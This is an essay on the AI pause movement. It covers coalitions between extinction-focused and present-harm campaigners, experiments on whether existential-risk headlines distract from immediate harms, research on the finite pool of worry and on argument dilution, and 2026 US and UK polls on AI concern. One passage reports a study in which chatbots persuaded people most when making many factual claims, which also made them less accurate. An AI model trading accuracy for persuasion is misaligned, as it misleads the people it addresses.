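The marchers had little in common beyond a wish to slow AI down. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". Many people told Transformer's reporter about data centres and water. When asked for his main concern, one man cited the thought experiment in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips.

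Some people on both sides were unhappy with the protest. A marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone liked the speech by PauseAI's global head but found most of the others "frankly dumb", and disliked lending his presence to a general protest against big technology companies. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* makes the opposite complaint, that there was too much "doomer" talk, which it calls "the worst possible popular front".

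The discussion afterwards showed how little such a varied group may agree on. At the first marcher's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table reported that what they could all agree on was that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

### The clear demand in San Francisco

The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco in July 2026 because of its demand. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if all the other major laboratories credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD", but admired a movement with an objective that someone could meet. He thought a pause would be good for the world even if the danger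 was less than existential. The crowd numbered in the low hundreds, about the same as in London.

Two months later, company heads moved some way towards what the marchers in both cities had demanded. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and Altman and Musk said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

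The marches may have contributed, but a researcher had also just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and more than a thousand employees had signed the July statement. A slowdown is less than the pause PauseAI demanded, but because the demand was specific, its supporters can tell how much of it they have won. Pull the Plug's supporters got neither citizens' assemblies nor protection from products already on sale.

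### The argument over the big tent

Before the London march, Miller wrote that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory, but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. One person replied that he worried about a "conflationary alliance", whose members unite around a word that each understands differently. They can march together for years without noticing the difference, because they only have to agree on what the word means when somebody drafts a law.

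Another respondent said that talking about present harms seemed more of a distraction than a help. He would feel differently if good policies were ready and politically feasible, and only needed more supporters. But the policies he thought would help were radical, such as an international pause negotiated with China or a law against private individuals owning more than eight of the chips used for AI. He expected governments to adopt them only if the people involved understood that companies were aiming for superintelligence and did not know how to control it.

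This is a strong objection to a coalition for a global treaty. It is a weaker objection to a coalition for a modest law, such as the AI liability bill that PauseAI UK also supports, because a legislator can vote to make developers pay for harm without knowing anything about superintelligence.

Others fear that someone more skilled will take over the public anger that campaigners create, much as Leicht fears that more popular causes will. One critic imagined AI companies forming a sham industry consortium that would decide which research was safe, stop their competitors and exempt their own work. A PauseAI organiser replied that a clear demand makes such tampering easier to notice. PauseAI Australia gave an example of how a mixed membership can help. When a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that took AI risk into account, a representative of another national branch warned within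 minutes that companies could abuse them. The representative had worked on climate campaigns and described how firms had done this with greenwashing.

Staying out of coalitions also has risks. After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer suggested that such violence might have been foreseeable once a technical community had sounded the alarm without first building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, one interviewee thought the scattered groups might find a common goal if they met regularly, though many others doubted it.

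### Two moratoria

Suppose two neighbours sign a petition to "pause AI". One is a homeowner whose electricity bill has risen since a data centre opened nearby. The other is an engineer who fears that companies will lose control of a superintelligence.

Their state bans new data centres until developers pay for their own power supply. The homeowner has what she wanted, but the engineer has gained very little, because the companies can train their next models in data centres they already own or build new ones in another state. Something similar has happened in Ireland, where worries about energy led to limits on new data-centre connections around Dublin for several years, according to the Tony Blair Institute. AI companies kept training more powerful models elsewhere.

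Suppose the major powers instead agree to stop training anything more capable than today's best systems. The engineer has what he wanted, but the homeowner's bill may keep rising, because companies still need data centres to run existing models for more and more customers. Sloan wrote that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the current models even if development stopped at once. If he is right, demand for new data centres could remain high during a pause in training.

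The petition therefore overstates the support for each law. If a legislator offers the construction ban, the homeowner can stop campaigning, and the engineer has to carry on without her. The size of the London march likewise overstates the support for a pause. Miller said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers, so a commenter calculated that only about 150 of the 300 marchers had come for a pause. Another participant guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI, which would mean that only about 75 had come for a pause.

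The neighbours could both support one law if it contained something for each of them. For instance, a state could let a developer build a large data centre only if the developer paid for its power and let inspectors check what was being trained there. But the homeowner would lose nothing if the developer persuaded legislators to drop the inspections, so the engineer could not count on her to defend them.

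Miller believes that PauseAI's name protects it from people who would distort its goals, because the name states its main demand. The name would not help the engineer here, because a politician could truthfully describe the construction ban as a pause. The engineer would do better with a petition that mentioned training, even if the homeowner then decided not to sign it.

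## Whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another

The engineer may also leave electricity bills off his petition because he fears that complaints about a data centre might make his neighbours less concerned about superintelligence. This could happen if people can worry about only so much at once, so that attention to one risk reduces attention to another, an effect called crowding out. Some campaigners who fear extinction avoid talking about near-term harms for this reason. The opposite complaint is better known, and in 2023 many critics said that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harms AI was already causing.

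### The charge of 2023

Shortly after the one-sentence statement came out, the journal Nature published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

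Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how worry about extinction would distract from other AI risks. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Rules aimed at superintelligence could even make other problems worse. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models might stop a rogue system from spreading, but it could also protect monopolies.

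They added that putting extinction first might impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This follows from their view that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, and that work on present harms would help to prevent it anyway. It doesn't follow from limited attention, since a bill on deepfakes takes up a legislature's time just as a bill on superintelligence does. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can use the same argument about limited attention to object to work on deepfakes.

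*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms into causal steps, and gives reasons to doubt most of them. One step is that such talk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms.

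Attention to one AI risk could crowd out attention to another in a person's mind, in the news or in a legislature, and the effect may differ among the three. A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same day, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a legislator may have time for only one AI bill. The evidence on legislatures would come from the record of legislation.

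### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less worried about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

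Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

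Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they said how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

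The table shows the estimated effects of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks an effect that was still statistically significant after correcting for the project's many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
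| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Only one estimate suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a slight rise. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely.

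People in all the groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, who had argued alongside Lazar and Howard in 2023 that more urgent harms should come first, praised the paper and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the fear had not come true in policy, since people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts.

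The experiments could also test the opposite fear, that talk of many harms reduces concern about extinction, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article plots this group's ratings but doesn't report an estimate of the effect, though anyone could calculate it from the public data. The result might differ from the published one. Most people already believe in biased software and fake videos but think extinction is unlikely, so their concern about extinction may be easier to displace.

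### What five headlines cannot show

Participants answered the questions right after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted even a week. Months of news coverage might strengthen a small effect through repetition, but it might also bore people or give critics time to reply.

Participants also gave up nothing to read about extinction. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring software, and readers can't worry about software they have never heard of. Rating scales don't force people to choose between risks, either. Someone can give both risks a nine, but when she has an hour to write to her representative, she will probably write about one of them.

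*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but says they leave open how institutions set agendas, spend money and choose what to regulate. The experiments do answer the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

### Worries that help each other

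In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that people should worry about AI's present harms instead of superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that hardly anyone argues this way about other subjects, for example by telling people to stop worrying about nuclear war because there is a civil war in Ethiopia, or to ignore police brutality because officers also fake evidence.

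Alexander, borrowing terms from economics, called two worries substitutes if more concern about one reduces concern about the other, and complements if it increases concern about the other. Worries about police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, since stories about either make people distrust the police. He found it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk are almost the only substitutes anyone mentions. He also doubted that critics could redirect money from long-term to near-term AI risk. Donors who fund research on superintelligence care about threats to humanity's survival, so if they gave up on AI they would probably turn to pandemics or nuclear war rather than algorithmic bias.

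Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument when Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He wrote that explaining a new way in which AI is frightening will not usually make its other dangers less frightening, and if anything will make them more so. He thought people should generally assume that claims that one risk distracts from another are false.

He allowed for exceptions when political attention is limited or when the remedy for one risk makes another worse, as with power concentration and misalignment. He also thought the AI ethics side had hurt the extinction side, the opposite of what critics claimed. Hostility to "AI ethics" had made even the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration, so officials who might have taken extinction seriously were less willing to listen. If he is right, a campaigner can lose an audience because her cause is associated with one they dislike, even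 if worrying about one risk doesn't leave people less able to worry about another.

The experiments support Mowshowitz's claim that these worries are rarely substitutes more strongly than his suggestion that they are complements. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, but in the third the effect was smaller and not significant.

### Climate change during the pandemic

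The opposing theory is the "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The theory holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm this, because people in Britain and the United States became more doubtful about climate change as the economy got worse.

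Covid-19 was a much harder test than any survey experiment could be, because it arrived suddenly, frightened almost everyone and dominated the news for months. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

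But people talked about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020. The drop on Facebook was larger. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that links about climate change fell by 80%, from 0.25% to 0.05% of all links that US users shared on a typical day. The percentage recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires.

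In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues proposed that attention is limited but worry is not. Weber co-wrote the paper, so she was testing her own theory. They found that as Covid spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier version of their work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism, a threat that has little in common with Covid.

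Researchers who study tweets are less sure. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), Smirnov and Hsieh found that when Covid cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found a similar pattern in nearly 24 million tweets, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years. But these studies measure what people chose to post, and the most anxious users may have switched to posting about the virus without becoming calmer about the climate. Surveys that ask the same people twice are better evidence of what they feel.

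Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, looked for the effect in Ukraine, where the competing threat was a war. In the autumn of 2023 they analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, about 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. If worry were a finite pool, the people most affected by the war should have been less worried about the weather. But the survey was done only once, and people who are anxious by nature may give high answers to both questions.

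The pandemic suggests that people can stop talking about a danger for months and remain almost as worried about it as before. This is only partly reassuring for campaigners, because politicians respond to letters and news stories, which depend on public attention. Evensen and colleagues also thought that decades of coverage might have made climate change a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Fear of extinction from AI is newer and may be easier to push aside.

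### What newspapers print about AI

Newspapers have limited space, and what they print affects what readers consider important. If talk of extinction had crowded out present harms in the news, coverage of those harms should have fallen after the warnings of 2023.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found that warnings about both short-term and long-term AI risks became more common in Swedish opinion pieces after the release of ChatGPT, and that those about short-term risks increased more. They read 74 pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023, and judged that 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 were about long-term or existential ones, and 32 had no central argument about risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no politician or campaign group wrote any of them.

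Coverage in other countries has similar priorities. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news reports from 27 countries into six risk categories. Existential risk came fifth, behind risks to society, legal rights, people's thinking and content safety, and ahead of environmental risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the press emphasises tangible harms such as misinformation more than researchers do.

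According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the share of news articles that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. More articles also mentioned unspecified "AI risks", which a reader could take to mean either deepfakes or extinction.

None of these studies can show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. Coverage of present harms might have grown even faster. Coverage of AI was also expanding, so editors could print more about both kinds of risk by printing less about other subjects. The two kinds of risk would compete more directly for space if readers tired of AI and editors cut back. Still, newspapers were printing far more about other risks, contrary to the claim made in 2023 that extinction had taken over the conversation.

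### Four arguments or one

A list can also weaken a warning without reducing anyone's capacity for worry. Hendrycks was concerned about this when he said that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". Suppose a listener rates the extinction argument 9 out of 10 for strength and three other arguments 5 each. If she adds the ratings, a campaigner who makes all four arguments scores 24 instead of 9. If she averages them, he scores 6 and would have done better to make only the extinction argument.

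Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated such a loss in *The Dilution Effect* (1981). They asked social work students to judge how likely a man was to abuse his child. Some students read only facts that seemed relevant, such as that he had a drinking problem. Others read the same facts mixed with irrelevant ones, such as that he managed a hardware store, and thought abuse less likely.

In *The Presenter's Paradox* (2012), Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz found that adding mildly favourable information can weaken the overall impression. They asked some people to put together an attractive offer and others to say what they would pay for it. Most of the sellers thought that adding a free song download to a music player and its case would improve the package, but buyers offered roughly $240 without the song and less than $180 with it. Similarly, people thought a $750 fine for littering was harsher than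 the same fine plus two hours of community service. Sellers seem to add up the value of the items while buyers average it, so a campaigner may be a poor judge of whether her own list of risks is too long.

Whether buyers average can depend on whether they see the options side by side. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee asked people to value a set of 24 intact dishes or a larger set that contained the same 24, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger, because they could see that it included the smaller one. Legislators rarely hear two versions of a pitch side by side, so they are more like the people who saw one set.

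How people respond to a long list of arguments also depends on their interest in the subject. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who did not expect to sit the exam found nine arguments more convincing than three, whether the arguments were good or bad. Those who expected to sit it paid attention to quality, and extra weak arguments made them less favourable to the exam. A long list of AI risks may therefore impress a casual reader but, if some of its arguments are weak, put off a legislator's adviser who has to read it closely.

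Even if listeners average the arguments they hear, a long list can persuade them more than one strong argument, because the average includes the opinion they started with. The psychologist Norman Anderson showed in 1965 that several equally good descriptions of a person make a better impression than two, and explained this by including the listener's initial impression in the average. On this account, an extra argument helps only if it is stronger than the impression the listener has already formed. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0 and gives that opinion the same weight as one argument. An extinction argument rated 9 moves her to 4.5, and three further arguments, each rated 5, move her to 4.8. A more sympathetic listener who starts at 3 would reach 6 after the first argument and fall to 5.4 after all four.

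A hostile listener may respond to only one argument instead of adding or averaging the strength of them all. Mowshowitz complained that if he lists five concerns, critics will attack the one they consider weakest and ignore the rest. In the example above, such a critic would reply to an argument rated 5 and never mention the one rated 9.

Experiments on political persuasion give mixed evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* describes a study in which chatbots tried to change people's political views. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each extra claim increased persuasion by about 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that the effects of separate claims add up, but all the claims supported the same conclusion, and the most persuasive methods also made the chatbots less accurate.

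The results of a survey experiment on climate policy look more like dilution. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite work by Genschel and colleagues, who asked more than 21,000 Europeans whether they supported fuel taxes. About 28% did when the question had no introduction, and about 40% did when it followed a sentence about the climate crisis. When the introduction also mentioned Covid or Russian aggression, support was only about 30%. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because job loss is itself a reason to regulate AI, whereas the other crises gave people no reason to tax fuel.

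A speaker may do more damage by ranking the dangers than by mentioning several of them. *Using the COVID-19 Economic Crisis to Frame Climate Change* describes two experiments in which people became less willing to support climate action after reading that it should be a lower priority than the pandemic. Someone who tells an audience to forget about extinction and deal with deepfakes, or who calls deepfakes trivial beside extinction, is also asking people to make one risk a lower priority, which merely mentioning both does not do.

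No published experiment appears to have tested whether people add or average the strength of several warnings about AI. In a simple test, researchers could show some people the warning about extinction alone and others the same warning followed by three that people find less convincing, then ask everyone how strongly they support the same law. If they also measured opinions beforehand, they could see whether the longer version works better on sceptics than on people already worried.

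## How worried the public is and how high it ranks AI

Most American voters are now already worried about AI. In a six-day Ipsos poll for Reuters that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that most Americans in a Politico poll earlier in September believed AI could destroy humanity.

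People can be concerned about a disaster without expecting it. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is very likely, could both tell a pollster that they are concerned.

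Many people also want AI to develop more slowly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, which is less than MIRI is asking for.

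Support for regulation also depends on what people think they are agreeing to. More than 90% of Americans consider it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter government regulation. Hardly anyone objects to guardrails, since the word suggests protection without indicating what people might have to give up. A legislator therefore cannot assume that 90% of her voters would support a treaty that shuts down frontier development.

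### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Whether people worry more about jobs or about losing control of AI depends on the question asked. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives further results from the AP-NORC survey, including what people want the government to prioritise. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports what workers told Gallup about their own jobs. The table shows these results alongside those from Ipsos.

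| Poll (2026) | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | Registered voters | AI is a threat to US workers | 84% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | Registered voters | They worry AI could get out of control and endanger humanity | 62% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | Protecting workers should be an extremely or very important priority | About 80% |
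| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | Keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority | About 80% |
| Gallup, published 15 September | Workers | They worry technology could make their own job obsolete | 27% |

Jobs lead by 22 points in the Ipsos poll, but jobs and human control are about level in the AP-NORC survey. People may support "human control" for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as wanting a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis. The AP-NORC result therefore doesn't show that people fear extinction as much as unemployment.

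Most voters think AI threatens workers, but Gallup found that only about a quarter of workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete. Gallup asked about technology in general, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Many people seem to worry about other people's jobs, which is a problem for the theory that jobs move people because the threat is personal. However, the share of workers who worry about their own job rose seven points in a year.

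People worry more about the misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans had significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". A campaigner who talks only about misalignment therefore leaves out the danger her listeners find easier to believe. If she talks only about misuse, they may conclude that AI is safe in the right hands.

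The fullest data from outside the United States comes from June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried that their child would make friends with an AI, and 69% that their child would have a romantic relationship with one. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

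Concern about losing control of AI was also around 60% in several polls, including Seismic's, so it was about as common as concern about jobs or relationships when people could express every worry they had. Extinction came last only in the later message test, which made people choose.

### AI as a voting issue

People can worry about AI and still base their vote on other issues, such as the economy. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,062 US adults, conducted between 28 September and 4 October, a month before the midterm elections. Among the 3,917 registered voters, 84% said the economy was very important to their vote. The future of democracy came next at 73%, ahead of healthcare at 68% and education at 62%, while 59% said the same about immigration and 57% about foreign policy.

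These percentages, which Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, are the shares of voters who told Pew that each issue was "very important". Voters can say this about every issue, so the percentages don't show how they would rank the issues against each other. The six percentages add up to 403, so the average voter called about four of the six issues very important. If 60% of voters said the same about AI, it could still rank last among the issues each of them called very important.

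Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported Gallup's results on 29 October, with the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. Gallup asked about 11 issues, and 50% of Americans called the economy "extremely important", according to 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same poll. That share is about two-fifths lower than Pew's from a few weeks earlier, but the gap surely reflects differences between the polls, since "extremely" is a stronger word than "very" and Pew's figure covers only registered voters. Because of such differences, a campaigner cannot compare AI's score in one poll with the economy's score in another.

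On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey had put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). Even Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was important but was not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern.

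The Seismic survey found the same gap between concern and priority a year earlier. Most people were worried about what AI might do to jobs and relationships, but they ranked AI itself below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change in importance.

A low rank for "AI" can hide some concern about it, because AI overlaps with other issues on the list. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If a pollster asked him to choose between AI and the economy, he might well choose the economy. AI also ranks much higher among a narrower set of issues. In an Ipsos poll, 84% of voters said AI threatened US workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

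This helps a campaigner who starts with jobs more than one who starts with extinction. A politician who already talks about wages can add AI to her speech without asking voters to change their priorities. Extinction is not on the usual list of issues. Theusch had also thought about extinction, and mentioned *The Terminator*, but said he had no way to control what happened.

AI's low ranking may also partly reflect what politicians have offered voters. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. A voter who fears superintelligence but sees no difference between the candidates on it has little reason to let it decide her vote. The ranking could change quickly if one party adopted the issue.

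### Republicans and Democrats

Majorities in both parties are uneasy about AI, but the Democratic majority is larger. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. That 22-point gap is slightly larger than the 19-point gap on stricter regulation in the Ipsos poll. The gap is wider still, at 26 points, on limiting data-centre construction, which 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported.

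Republicans and Democrats differ least on the goals that campaigners against catastrophic risk share with unions. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), but a campaigner who wants Republican support would do better to start with protecting workers than with the environment.

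Opinions about the president are harder to interpret. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) covers the Ipsos poll, in which 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% said this of Congress. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but within days Kiley and colleagues found that 68% disapproved of his performance overall. People who dislike a president tend to rate him poorly on everything, so the 67% may be a poor measure of what people think of his handling of AI. The third of Republicans in the Ipsos poll is more informative, because most Republicans have no general wish to criticise him.

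### What people name without a prompt

Poll questions that mention AI remind people of it. Rethink Priorities avoided this in an online survey of 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 by asking them to write in, without any options to choose from, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%).

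In 2023 YouGov had asked the British public a similar question but had people pick up to three possible causes from a list. About 17% picked AI. People picked about two causes on average, whereas nearly everyone gave Rethink Priorities three answers, so YouGov's percentages should have been lower. Climate change's share was lower in the YouGov poll, at 38%, but AI's was nearly twice as high as in the Rethink Priorities survey.

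Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction unprompted, but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. If people haven't thought of the danger, campaigners need to tell them about it, but if they are embarrassed, it may help more to show them that respectable people share their fear, as the 2023 statement on extinction was meant to do.

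Blank spaces also have a drawback, because people may name AI just to fill them. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink Priorities suspected that this was because these supporters seldom named climate change and so had a space left.

The 9% comes from a survey that predates Soares and Yudkowsky's book and the company heads' calls for a slowdown, and many more people might think of AI today. The gap between the 9% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure the effect of a prompt, because the polls covered different countries and years, and one asked about concern while the other asked for the likeliest causes. Campaigners who practise message discipline want people to think of the danger without being prompted, so they could learn more about their success by repeating the open question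 every year than by asking people again whether they are concerned.

### Whether concern has risen or fallen

Accounts of the trend before 2026 conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60%, but they also cited polls that suggested a decline in concern about AI harms. Both could be true if the polls asked about different things. For example, someone who uses a chatbot at work every day may stop worrying about it but stay just as worried about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues did not give the wording of the question behind the 60% figure, so it is unclear whether the same question would have shown a decline.

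The 62% in the Ipsos poll suggests that opinion remained stable, though it could have fallen and recovered in between. Polls on jobs also leave the trend unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and by October 2026, 84% of voters called AI a threat to workers. These figures don't show a 13-point rise in the same fear, because a threat to workers could also mean lower pay or worse conditions.

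Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence. Gallup found a rise in fear of losing a job to technology, and Ipsos found that opposition to the US government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. Neither question was about extinction.

### What Google searches add

Search data might seem a better guide than polls to what people care about, because people search unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues used such data to contrast the few searches for "AI extinction" with the rise in searches for "AI regulation" after Adam Raine's suicide.

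Google Trends shows relative interest, not the number of searches. It sets the busiest moment in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to match, so one very large spike can make years of modest interest look like almost nothing.

Counts of searches for "AI extinction" also miss people who use other words. A person frightened by a news story might search for "superintelligence", "will AI kill us" or the name of the scientist she saw on television, or she might ask a chatbot instead. People can also search out of curiosity or disbelief, or for homework, as easily as out of fear. The data are reasonable evidence that Raine's story made more people look up regulation for a while, but weak evidence that hardly anyone was thinking about extinction.

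### What polls cannot explain

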